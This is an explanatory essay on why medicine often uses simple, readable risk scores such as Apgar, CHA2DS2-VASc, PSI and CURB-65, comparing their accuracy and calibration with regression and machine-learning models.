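# Why Medicine Accepted Less Accurate but Legible Models

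## Clinical risk scores and what makes a model legible

Virginia Apgar, an anaesthesiologist in New York, invented the Apgar score, a rating from 0 to 10 of a newborn's condition. Delivery-room staff give the score one minute after birth and again at five minutes. It is an early example of a risk score, a rule that turns a few facts about a patient into a number, which clinicians use to estimate the chance of an outcome such as death or a broken hip. Doctors still rely on many such short scores, often where more powerful statistical or machine-learning models exist.

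Apgar (1953), in *A Proposal for a New Method of Evaluation of the Newborn Infant*, chose five signs and gave each of them 0, 1 or 2 points. The current version, as MSD Manuals' *Apgar Score* sets it out, has barely changed:

| Sign | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Blue or pale all over | Pink body, blue hands and feet | Pink all over |
| Heart rate | None | Under 100 a minute | Over 100 a minute |
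| Response to a catheter in the nose | None | Grimace | Sneeze or cough |
| Muscle tone | Limp | Some bending of the limbs | Active |
| Breathing | None | Slow or irregular | Good, with crying |

Suppose a nurse sees a baby with a heart rate of 120 and irregular breathing. The baby grimaces at the catheter, bends its arms and legs a little, and has a pink body with blue hands. Its Apgar score is 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 6. A doctor who thinks the score should be 7 can say which sign they would score differently, and both can look at the baby again.

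Apgar also compared the scores with deaths among about a thousand babies at the Sloane Hospital for Women. Nine of the 65 who scored 0 to 2 died (14%), as did two of the 182 who scored 3 to 7 (1.1%) and one of the 772 who scored 8 or more (0.13%). A baby who scored 6 was therefore in a group in which about one in ninety died.

Apgar designed the score to be convenient. In a later paper, *The Newborn (Apgar) Scoring System*, she recalled choosing signs that needed no special equipment and that staff could learn easily. Observing all five should take no more than five seconds, and the circulating nurse could do it. Apgar thought heart rate the most informative sign and colour much the least satisfactory, yet both carry up to two points. In *Neonatal assessment in the delivery room*, Rüdiger, Braun and colleagues (2015) attribute the equal weights to the wish for a score that staff could work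 out without interfering with care. They add that other scores predict an individual baby's outcome more reliably, but they doubt that this matters much in routine practice.

Anyone can add up an Apgar score, but two people may rate the same baby differently. In a study of 27,176 births, Apgar found that the share of babies with a perfect 10 at one minute ranged from 0.6% to 31.1% across hospitals. In Finnish data, where the midwife who delivered the baby also gave the score, the share was 83%. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, in *The Apgar Score* (2015), call the score a convenient way to report a baby's condition and warn against using it to predict whether an individual baby will die.

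### Regressions and neural networks

Apgar set the points by judgement. Many later models get their weights from data, and the standard tool is logistic regression. It multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or a previous fracture, and each b is its weight. If the weight for a previous fracture were 0.7, having had one would double the odds of the outcome (e^0.7 is about 2), whatever else was true of the patient. Statisticians can round such weights into whole-number points that a nurse can add.

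A neural network also multiplies and adds, but in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts all the weights together until the network's output fits the data. A large network can have billions of weights, and a single weight usually has no meaning that a doctor could check against a textbook.

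### How to tell whether a model is any good

The usual measure of accuracy in this field is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Take five patients, two of whom went on to have a stroke:

| Patient | Predicted risk | Stroke? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Yes |
| B | 60% | No |
| C | 40% | Yes |
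| D | 20% | No |
| E | 10% | No |

Pairing each patient who had a stroke (A and C) with each who did not (B, D and E) gives six pairs. The model ranks A above B, D and E, and ranks C above D and E but below B, so it orders five of the six pairs correctly. The AUC is that fraction, 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. If every risk in the table were halved, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the model would predict about one stroke where two occurred. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match the rates that occur, and a model can have a good AUC but poor calibration, or the reverse. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a full and a simplified model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, the full model had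 an AUC of 0.84 and the simplified one 0.80. Both badly underestimated the risk, and the full model was slightly worse. Sepsis was 1.5 times as common as the full model predicted and 1.4 times as common as the simplified one predicted. The ranking may be enough for a nurse deciding whom to see first, but a doctor who tells a patient "your risk is 20%" needs a well-calibrated model.

A model tends to do better on both measures when it is tested on the patients its makers used to build it. Apgar's own figures, for example, give an AUC of about 0.90 for death, counting pairs across the three bands with half a point for ties. But the data included twelve deaths, and Apgar drew the bands after seeing them. Rüdiger and colleagues tested a version with the same five signs on 1,855 babies born before 32 weeks, in 20 intensive care units across 12 countries. Its AUC for death was 0.68 at one minute.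 The comparison is rough because these babies were all very premature and received modern care, and the study left out those who died in the delivery room.

Models can perform much worse in external validation, which means testing them on patients from places or periods they were not built on. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled independent tests on more than 900,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. At two of the hospitals the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than chance.

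### Readable, explained and secret models

A legible model, which many sources call "interpretable", is one that a competent user can read and check in full. The Apgar score is an example. An opaque model is one whose workings users cannot read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) points out that a model can be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to follow or because its owner keeps it secret.

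Whether a model is legible depends on its inputs as well as its type. Grote (2023) notes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that logistic regression and decision trees (branching series of yes-or-no questions) are the textbook legible models. But Zachary Lipton, in KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, asked what happens to that legibility when a regression has a million inputs, or inputs so heavily processed that nobody knows what they stand for. The regression in Möller, Rietz and colleagues' *An enhanced Fracture Risk Evaluation Model (FREM) using national health data* (2025) is a milder case. It uses 116 diagnosis codes and 20 types of medicine to estimate fracture risk in Danish men aged 65 and over. Gynaecological anti-infectives, which Danish doctors occasionally prescribe to men, were among the medicines that counted most. A reader can find that weight in the list, but would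 struggle to say whether it makes medical sense. Rudin accepts that legibility comes in degrees and depends on the field, and treats a small number of inputs as a useful guide because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

Many developers keep the complicated model and use a second method to explain its output after the fact. For a patient at high risk of kidney failure, such a method might attribute 25% of the prediction to age and 20% to high blood pressure. The second method only approximates how the model works. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record and never uses race. Since both facts correlate with race in the data, a second model could imitate its predictions fairly well with a rule about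 race, but that rule would be a false account of how the first model works.

Medical imaging has a version of the same problem. Saliency maps are heat maps that mark the parts of a scan that influenced a network. Grote describes an experiment in which researchers compared the maps from a trained network with those from an untrained one, and often found them much the same. A map that looks much the same whether or not the network was trained can't show much about what the network learned. Grote still thinks these maps can catch glaring errors, such as a network that detects Covid-19 from text printed on the X-ray. That seems right, but catching such errors is a much smaller task than checking the whole model.

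FRAX, a calculator for the ten-year risk of a fracture, is opaque because its developers have never published the weights. Mayer, Keevil and Hansen (2022) complain about this in *Concerns about Race and Ethnicity within the United States Fracture Risk Assessment*. FRAX's inputs are about as plain as those of the Apgar score. *An overview of the use of the fracture risk assessment tool (FRAX)* lists seven yes-or-no questions, on matters such as smoking and a parent's broken hip, plus age, sex, body mass index and, if available, a bone density reading.

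The three critics knew from published descriptions that the American version of the calculator multiplies the risk by a correction factor for race, but they could not inspect the rest of the formula. They could only enter imaginary patients and see the results. One was a 65-year-old woman with a previous wrist fracture and low bone density. Her calculated risk of a major fracture was 21% if she was entered as White and 9.6% if she was entered as Black, and no other single yes-or-no risk factor would bring the lower figure back up to 21%.

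Publishing a model's parameters can remedy secrecy but not complexity. The owners of FRAX could make it far easier to check by publishing a page of numbers, but publishing the billions of weights in a large neural network would not help a doctor understand it.

### Three claims to test

The usual story about medicine is that clinicians adopted legible models, that these were less accurate than opaque ones, and that clinicians chose them because they were legible. Whether these three claims are true matters now because AI developers are deciding whether to keep their systems' reasoning readable even where that reduces performance.

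The claim that medicine adopted legible models needs some qualification. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78 health care organisations were running the second version of Epic's sepsis model by May 2025. That version combines far too many decision trees for a person to read through.

Accuracy is more contested. The dispute is over the accuracy gap, which is the difference in accuracy between the best opaque model and the best legible model on the same patients. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and legibility a myth for data that come as a table of meaningful facts, and had yet to find a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Grote replies that basically all the recent breakthroughs in medical machine learning have come from deep neural networks. The two positions conflict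 less than they seem to, because many of Grote's examples involve images, and Rudin agrees that deep learning brought major gains there.

Comparing models tested on different patients tells us very little about whether complexity improves accuracy. Epic's first sepsis model, a regression, scored 0.65 in the pooled tests, while *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports 0.82 to 0.92 for the more complex second version. Some of that gain may come from local data rather than complexity, because hospitals train the second version on their own patients, as Dutta and colleagues explain.

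Motive is the hardest of the three to establish, because legible models also tend to be cheap, quick and easy to teach. Apgar gave practical reasons of this kind for her score. It also replaced a simpler method, in which doctors timed a baby's first breath or first cry. And medicine accepts a good deal of opacity elsewhere. The philosopher Alex John London, whose argument Grote discusses, observes that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, provided that trials show they work, and thinks models should face the same test. Grote objects that a drug's effect usually carries over from one hospital to the next, while a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. If that is what worries clinicians, they may want legibility mainly to spot such failures, and good local testing might satisfy them just as well.

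## How a points score is built and how much accuracy it gives up

Apgar chose her points by judgement. Many later scores began as logistic regressions, which researchers simplified so that doctors could calculate them without a computer. This simplification loses some accuracy. The original regression may also be less accurate than a more complex model, and most published comparisons measure only this second loss.

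### From regression to points

Suppose researchers want to predict who will have a heart attack within ten years, among people aged 55 to 84. They pick four facts that doctors already record (age, diabetes, smoking and chronic kidney disease), follow a large group of patients and fit a logistic regression. All the numbers in this example are invented:

total = −3.4 + 0.045 × (age − 60) + 0.40 × diabetes + 0.70 × smoking + 1.10 × kidney disease

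The last three facts count as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the logistic formula turns the total into a probability. To make a score, the researchers cut age into three bands and give everyone in a band the weight for its middle age (60, 70 or 80). Then they divide every weight by the smallest one, 0.40, and round to the nearest whole number:

| Fact | Weight | Weight ÷ 0.40 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
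| Age 55–64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Age 65–74 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Age 75–84 | 0.90 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Diabetes | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Smoking | 0.70 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Kidney disease | 1.10 | 2.8 | 3 |

Each point is now worth 0.40, so the researchers can work out the risk for every possible score once and print it:

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 3.2% | 4.7% | 6.9% | 10.0% | 14.2% | 19.8% | 26.9% | 35.4% | 45.0% |

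For a 74-year-old smoker with diabetes and healthy kidneys, the full regression gives −3.4 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.70 = −1.67, a risk of 15.8%. The score is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, for which the table gives 14.2%. The points undercount age and slightly overcount smoking, and the two errors partly cancel. A year later, the regression gives 16.5%, but the patient has moved up an age band, so the score rises to 5 and the risk in the table rises to 19.8%.

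Banding causes the most visible loss of accuracy in this example, and rounding adds a smaller error. The model also loses accuracy earlier, when researchers leave out facts that are hard to collect or ignore interactions, where the effect of one fact depends on another. If smoking did more harm to people with diabetes, separate points for smoking and diabetes could not reflect the extra harm. In the Dutch sepsis test described earlier, simplifying the model lowered its AUC by 0.04.

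Sullivan, Massaro and D'Agostino (2004) described a points system of this kind for the heart-risk equations from the Framingham study, a long-running study of heart disease in a Massachusetts town. Its appeal was that doctors and patients could use it without a calculator or computer. That advantage has mostly disappeared, but points systems remain common, even in software that could run the full equation.

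### Why crude weights lose so little

Rounding 1.8 up to 2 looks careless, but much cruder weights than that can work. The psychologist Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, went back to five prediction tasks that he and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, had analysed. They had put all the variables on a common scale and made sure that each pointed in the right direction. Then they had picked the weights at random, ten thousand times for each task, and also tried making all the weights equal. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the truth:

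| Task | Human judges | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

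Equal weights predicted grades and faculty ratings better than the fitted regression did, but did clearly worse on psychosis. Sample size probably explains much of this difference, because regression weights are unstable in small samples. Dawes wrote that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per variable to beat equal weights on new cases. The psychosis data had about 78 patients per variable and the grades data had nine students.

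The mathematical reason is that changing the weights near their best values barely changes the predictions, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". Take two uncorrelated variables X and Y, each with a variance of 1, and compare the formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y. The first gives Y twice the weight of X, and the second does the reverse. Yet their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so they correlate at 4/5, or 0.80. If X and Y themselves correlate at 0.5, as many measures of ill health might, the correlation between the formulas rises to 0.93.

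Even when factors interact, a simple sum can be quite accurate. In the ellipse task, the experimenters set each value by multiplying size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products, so the true formula consisted entirely of interactions. A plain sum of the three still correlated with it at 0.97, because increasing any one of them always raised the value. A sum works much less well when a fact raises the risk for some patients and lowers it for others.

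Dawes concluded that what matters is choosing the right variables and then adding them up. But in medicine, the predicted risks also need to be at the right level, which neither correlation nor AUC measures. Ustun and Rudin (2016) warn in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that rounding and rescaling can spoil a score's calibration in ways that are hard to fix.

### Regression against machine learning

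Dawes compared simple formulas with regressions. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examined 71 clinical studies from 2016 and 2017 that had tried both regression and machine learning. It checked their 282 comparisons for unfairness, such as giving the two methods different variables or testing them badly. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. In the 137 at high risk, machine learning was ahead by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. One common fault was tuning a model on all the data, including the patients later used to test it, which tends to make flexible models look better than they are.

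This result is too weak to prove that complexity gains nothing, though it is often quoted as proof. The uncertainty around the estimate of zero allowed for a true difference of about 0.03 in either direction, for an AUC near 0.75. The regressions were also often poorly made. Only seven of the 71 studies checked whether a variable's effect followed a curve, and 63 did not mention interactions. The machine learning was typical of the period. Twenty-six studies used neural networks, and only three of those clearly used more than one hidden layer. The median study had 1,250 patients.

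Some newer comparisons on ordinary tables still find almost no gap. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten kinds of model to identify which of 442,067 American survey respondents had ever had a heart attack. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8405, an additive model, whose curves a reader can inspect, had 0.8430, and the best of the ten, TabICL, had 0.8440. TabICL is a neural network trained in advance on many other tables, so it can make predictions from a new one without any fitting.

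The choice of questions mattered about ten times as much as the choice of model. When the team removed two items, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest CT scan, every model lost about 0.05. Both items can be consequences of a heart attack, so a model that uses them is partly detecting the care that followed. Respondents were reporting past heart attacks, so the study did not test the prediction of new ones.

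Calibration is harder to compare, because nobody knows a real patient's true risk. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) avoided this problem by using simulated patients. The study tested three pre-trained table models. The main one, TabPFN-3.5, matched a lightly corrected logistic regression in 44 of 48 scenarios, within a margin fixed beforehand, and did better in the other four, all of which had only 200 patients and an outcome that affected 3% of them. In a thousand randomly drawn designs, the three models were clearly better than the regression in 25% to 38% and clearly worse in none. Most of the designs in which they were better had small samples and many variables.

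That is a change from older machine learning. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, may need more than 20 times as many outcomes per variable as a regression. *Machine learning model for ACLF risk in decompensated cirrhosis* shows what can happen with too few outcomes. Its random forest scored 0.833 on the 252 patients used to train the models, against 0.776 for logistic regression. On 108 other patients it scored 0.700, against 0.724, although with so few patients neither difference means much.

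Other tables do show a gap. In *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026), which used 74 facts about surgical patients, boosted trees (a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) had an AUC of 0.849, while logistic regression and a random forest had AUCs between 0.809 and 0.821. For high blood pressure, *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension* reports two pooled comparisons, and machine learning was ahead in both, by 0.82 to 0.78 in one and 0.76 to 0.75 in the other. The models and patients behind those averages varied too much for either comparison to predict results in a particular clinic.

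On tables of a few dozen facts, the gap between a regression and the best opaque model seems to range from zero to about 0.04. That gap doesn't include any accuracy lost by shortening the regression to a points score. A six-item score is much easier to check than a regression with 74 inputs, but it would probably do worse.

### Whole health records

The comparison changes when a model can use a patient's entire coded history. CLMBR, for example, is a neural network pre-trained on sequences of diagnoses, prescriptions and other events. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports benchmark results in which CLMBR had an average AUC of 0.824 for three hospital outcomes (a long stay, a move to intensive care, and readmission), against 0.719 for logistic regression. But regression did better on new diagnoses, at 0.749 against 0.707 for CLMBR. For coeliac disease, CLMBR's AUC was only 0.557.

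Simpler methods may also be able to achieve some of CLMBR's lead. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) used the same collection of records but reduced each patient's record to counts of how often each type of diagnosis or drug appeared, in the past year and before that. When the team tested each patient's earliest record, models using these counts had the best AUC in five of eight tasks, a set of language models that first summarised the record in prose had the best in the other three, and CLMBR had the best in none. Gao and colleagues describe the count-based approach as interpretable. Its inputs are, but there are 776 of them, and nobody can fully check the boosted trees or the pre-trained network that combine them.

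Larger pre-trained models have widened the accuracy gap. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.911 for predicting bladder cancer with its largest model, against 0.819 for boosted trees. If a screening programme accepted false alarms for 1% of the people without the disease, the large model would catch 30% of the cancers and the boosted trees 12.5%. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) reports that a pre-trained model predicted several cancers, including breast, lung and pancreas, better three years ahead than boosted trees did one year ahead. Both studies used boosted trees as the simple option, so the gap would very likely be wider for a short points score.

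### Rudin's case and the optimised scores

Rudin's claim that the accuracy gap is usually a myth holds up fairly well for tabular data with meaningful variables. Her reasoning resembles Dawes's flat maximum. For many problems, a large number of quite different models fit the data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. On this view, developers see a gap because they did not look hard enough for the simple model. Most comparisons do use a carefully tuned opaque model and an off-the-shelf regression.

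Ustun and Rudin built a method, RiskSLIM, to do the looking. The usual recipe selects variables, fits a regression, rescales and rounds, and nobody can tell how much each step has cost. RiskSLIM searches directly among scores with small whole-number points for the one that minimises

average of log(1 + e^(−y × s)) + C × (number of facts used)

Here s is the patient's total, including a constant, and y is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not. The first part is the same penalty an ordinary logistic regression minimises, and it grows as the total moves further towards the wrong outcome. The second part adds a penalty, C, for each extra fact. Developers can add other rules, such as a maximum number of facts.

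The search is slow because whole numbers rule out the usual shortcuts. But when it finishes, it proves that no other score obeying the same rules fits the training data better. If the best possible score is still poor, the developers know that their rules are too strict and that better rounding won't help. The proof covers only scores that follow these rules, so it can't show whether a neural network would have done better.

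Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital, using the method to build a score for seizures in intensive care, which became 2HELPS2B. Many of these seizures cause no visible convulsions, so staff can find them only with an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* describes the score's six items as the patient's seizure history and five patterns in the EEG. In October 2026, *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* tested a further use for the score, as a guide to recovery and death.

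Optimising a score does not always close the accuracy gap. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) substantially improved a hospital's existing fall-risk score while keeping it readable, but boosted trees still did better. For a hospital that already uses the old score, the improvement may matter more than the remaining gap, since staff can adopt the new points without changing how they work.

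### Images, waveforms and text

2HELPS2B also shows a limit of Rudin's argument. Five of the score's six items are EEG patterns that a trained person must first recognise. The arithmetic is legible, but the specialist's judgement in recognising those patterns, which is the harder part of the job, is not.

Dawes had noticed the same division of labour. He describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded several features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. The doctors observed the tissue well but combined their observations poorly, so a simple formula could take over the combining.

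A points score can't work directly from raw images or signals. One pixel of an X-ray or one instant of a heart trace means nothing on its own, so a person or a neural network must first produce a list of meaningful facts to attach points to. Hu and colleagues treat machine learning's superiority on medical images and text as settled and also count scans and signals among its strengths, but they argue that most clinical tables are too small, noisy and simple to benefit from it. No legible model competes with opaque ones on raw images, and hospitals already use opaque models to read them. A developer can have a network fill in the score's items and leave the final sum readable, but then a doctor can check only the sum.

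### A weak score that guidelines kept

Guideline committees would probably have replaced CHA₂DS₂-VASc if they cared mainly about accuracy. Doctors use this score to estimate stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots that lead to strokes. Anticoagulants prevent many of these strokes but cause bleeding, so doctors want to know which patients are at enough risk to need them.

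A panel of experts chose the items and points for an earlier version, CHADS₂. Lip and colleagues extended it in 2010, and *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases* lists the points in the extended score. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and age 65 to 74 each add 1 point. An earlier stroke and age 75 or over each add 2. A 70-year-old woman with high blood pressure therefore scores 3.

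The score ranks patients poorly. *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification* puts the AUC of all such scores at about 0.65. *Prognostic value of interleukin-34 and interleukin-38* quotes 0.60 for CHA₂DS₂-VASc.

*Tailored Practical Management of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* compares CHA₂DS₂-VASc with two of its more accurate rivals. Among 60,594 patients, ATRIA had an AUC of 0.70 and CHA₂DS₂-VASc had 0.68. The ABC-stroke score adds blood tests to age and medical history. In the patients used to develop the ABC-stroke score, its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.62 for CHA₂DS₂-VASc. In 1,400 other patients, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.58.

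ATRIA and ABC-stroke are points scores too, and a doctor can read them about as easily as CHA₂DS₂-VASc, so legibility can't explain why guidelines preferred the less accurate score. Convenience explains more of the preference, at least over ABC-stroke, because CHA₂DS₂-VASc needs no blood test. The European Society of Cardiology's 2020 guideline accepted that CHA₂DS₂-VASc is only modestly good at finding the patients who will have strokes. It defended the score on the grounds that patients with the lowest scores have a stroke rate below 1% a year and can safely go without treatment. This is a reasonable defence of a low AUC, because the treatment decision depends on one cut-off near the bottom of the scale, but it is a weaker reason to prefer CHA₂DS₂-VASc to ATRIA, which was better mainly at identifying low-risk patients.

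In 2024, the society dropped the point for female sex from the score, leaving CHA₂DS₂-VA. It did so mainly on the grounds that the point complicated practice and did not fit patients who are transgender, non-binary or taking sex hormones, rather than to improve accuracy. The point had rarely affected treatment anyway, because guidelines had set a higher threshold for women to offset it. *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification* found that the two versions differed only marginally in accuracy among Finnish patients.

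## Scores that spread and diagnostic programs that did not

CHA₂DS₂-VASc and its rivals are all easy to read, so comparing them shows little about how much doctors care about legibility. A better test would compare tools that differ in legibility but are equally convenient, or the reverse. A few medical tools come close. One research team published a score for intensive care and then produced a partly secret one. Another wrote a program that could explain every step of its advice but was slow to use. Many clinicians had also long rejected formulas of every kind, including very simple ones, which complicates the comparison.

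### Formulas against clinical judgement

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that had compared a formula's predictions with those of clinicians or counsellors. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well in every study. The human judges often had more information. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted students' college grades after interviewing them and reading their personality tests and an eight-page form. An equation that used only an aptitude test and high-school grades was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

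In one of the medical studies, Wittman rated 343 people with schizophrenia on 30 items before they had electroshock treatment, then added up each patient's ratings using weights chosen by judgement. The scale predicted the right one of five outcomes for 81% of patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl suspect that the psychiatrists' forecasts somewhat influenced how staff later judged the outcomes, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were.

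Grove and others later pooled 136 studies from medicine, psychology, criminal justice and business. Counting a gap such as 60% correct against 50% as a clear difference, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the human judges were more accurate in eight, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. The formula never had more information than the judges, and in most studies it had less. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

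Most practitioners carried on using their own judgement. Grove and Meehl suggested six reasons:

- fear of losing their jobs
- damage to their self-image
- attachment to their theories
- a belief that formulas dehumanise patients
- dislike of being beaten by a computer
- poor scientific training, which they thought the most important

The list does not include opacity, which would have been an odd complaint. The earliest formula they describe, from 1928, predicted whether a prisoner would succeed on parole by counting how many of 21 facts were in the prisoner's favour.

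The list is conjecture by Grove and Meehl, who were losing patience with their colleagues and did not ask practitioners for their reasons. They did answer one objection that comes close to a demand for legibility, that an assessment is meant to understand a person and not to predict what the person will do. They called this "an immoral argument", because patients and taxpayers were paying for good decisions. But a clinician who wants to understand the patient may be as dissatisfied with a readable formula as with an unreadable one, because a readable formula shows how the number was calculated but does not explain why the patient is ill.

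### Two readable scores for pneumonia

When someone catches pneumonia outside hospital, doctors must decide whether to admit them. Two scores can help by estimating the risk of death within 30 days. CURB-65 gives one point each for confusion, high urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and age 65 or over. The Pneumonia Severity Index (PSI) uses 20 variables. MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* lists its points, which range from 10 for heart failure to 30 for cancer. Men also get one point for each year of age, and women get their age minus 10.

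Here is how the two scores treat a 62-year-old man with cancer and a racing heart:

| Fact about the patient | PSI | CURB-65 |
|---|---|---|
| Male, aged 62 | 62 | 0 |
| Cancer | 30 | not an item |
| Heart rate 130 a minute | 10 | not an item |
| Alert, breathing 24 times a minute | 0 | 0 |
| Blood pressure 125/75 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal urea | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else normal | 0 | not an item |
| **Total** | **102** | **0** |

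A Pneumonia Severity Index (PSI) total from 91 to 130 puts a patient in class IV, the second-highest risk class, and guidelines recommend admission. In *Protein C activity as a potential prognostic factor for nursing home-acquired pneumonia*, 12 of the 111 class IV patients with community-acquired pneumonia (10.8%) died in hospital. A CURB-65 score of 0 suggests treatment at home, and Guideline Central's *IDSA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* gives a death rate of 0.6% for that score.

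The scores can also disagree in the other direction. An otherwise healthy 25-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 85 who is breathing 32 times a minute has a PSI of 65, which is low risk because his age adds so few points. His CURB-65 score is 2, which is high enough to recommend admission. In both cases a doctor can find the reason for the disagreement in a minute or so. The two scores are about equally legible, though the PSI takes much more work to calculate.

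The PSI takes more work than CURB-65 but is slightly more accurate. The same study of pneumonia patients found an AUC of 0.82 for the PSI and 0.79 for CURB-65. Tagore, Kanjolia and colleagues (2026), in *CURB-65 for community-acquired pneumonia severity using severity index*, found 0.84 and 0.79 in 320 patients. *Utility of pneumonia severity assessment tools for mortality prediction in healthcare-associated pneumonia* pooled published results for pneumonia linked to earlier health care and found 0.70 and 0.67, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The PSI also classes slightly more patients as low risk, 47% compared with 43% for CURB-65, according to figures quoted in MDedge's *When should you admit a patient with suspected CAP?*

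Machine learning improves on the PSI by a similar amount. *The pneumonia severity index*, by Wang, Willis and Yih, compared the PSI with nine kinds of model on 34,720 American patients. The PSI had an AUC of 0.77, and a random forest had 0.81. When the team handled missing blood-acidity tests differently, the PSI had 0.76, while a neural network and a plain logistic regression both reached 0.80. This suggests that the gain came mostly from fitting new weights to these patients rather than from using more complex models. The comparison also put the PSI at a disadvantage, because the team's list of PSI items omits altered mental state, which is worth 20 points.

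The PSI has much better trial evidence than CURB-65. *Reasons Why Emergency Department Providers Do Not Rely on the Pneumonia Severity* (Aujesky, McCausland and colleagues, 2009) cites several randomised trials and other prospective studies in which the PSI safely reduced admissions of low-risk patients. In one of the trials, researchers randomly assigned 224 patients in PSI classes II and III to treatment at home or in hospital and found no difference in deaths. Kaal, op de Hoek and colleagues knew of no earlier study of CURB-65's effect on admissions when they wrote *Outcomes of community-acquired pneumonia using the Pneumonia Severity Index versus the CURB-65* (2023).

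Guidelines draw different conclusions from this evidence. The 2019 American guideline prefers the PSI because it discriminates better, although AAFP's *Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, a summary for family doctors, notes that the supporting evidence is low quality. The American Thoracic Society's newer guideline, *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025), addresses four other questions and does not change that preference. American emergency physicians accept either score, according to MDCalc's *community acquired pneumonia*. In England, NICE's *Quality statement 4* calls for hospitals to use CURB-65. According to *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia and the role of Clinical Decision Support* (Hatton, Atkin and colleagues, 2026), the guidelines that favour CURB-65 do so because it is simpler and predicts about as well.

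The Netherlands best shows which score doctors choose for themselves, because the Dutch guideline doesn't recommend one over another. Kaal and colleagues used a survey of hospital doctors to sort 59 general and teaching hospitals by score. Twenty-five used CURB-65, 19 used the PSI and 15 used both. Seven of the eight university hospitals, which the main analysis left out, also used CURB-65. The easier score was more common, but 34 of the 59 hospitals used the PSI despite its 20 variables.

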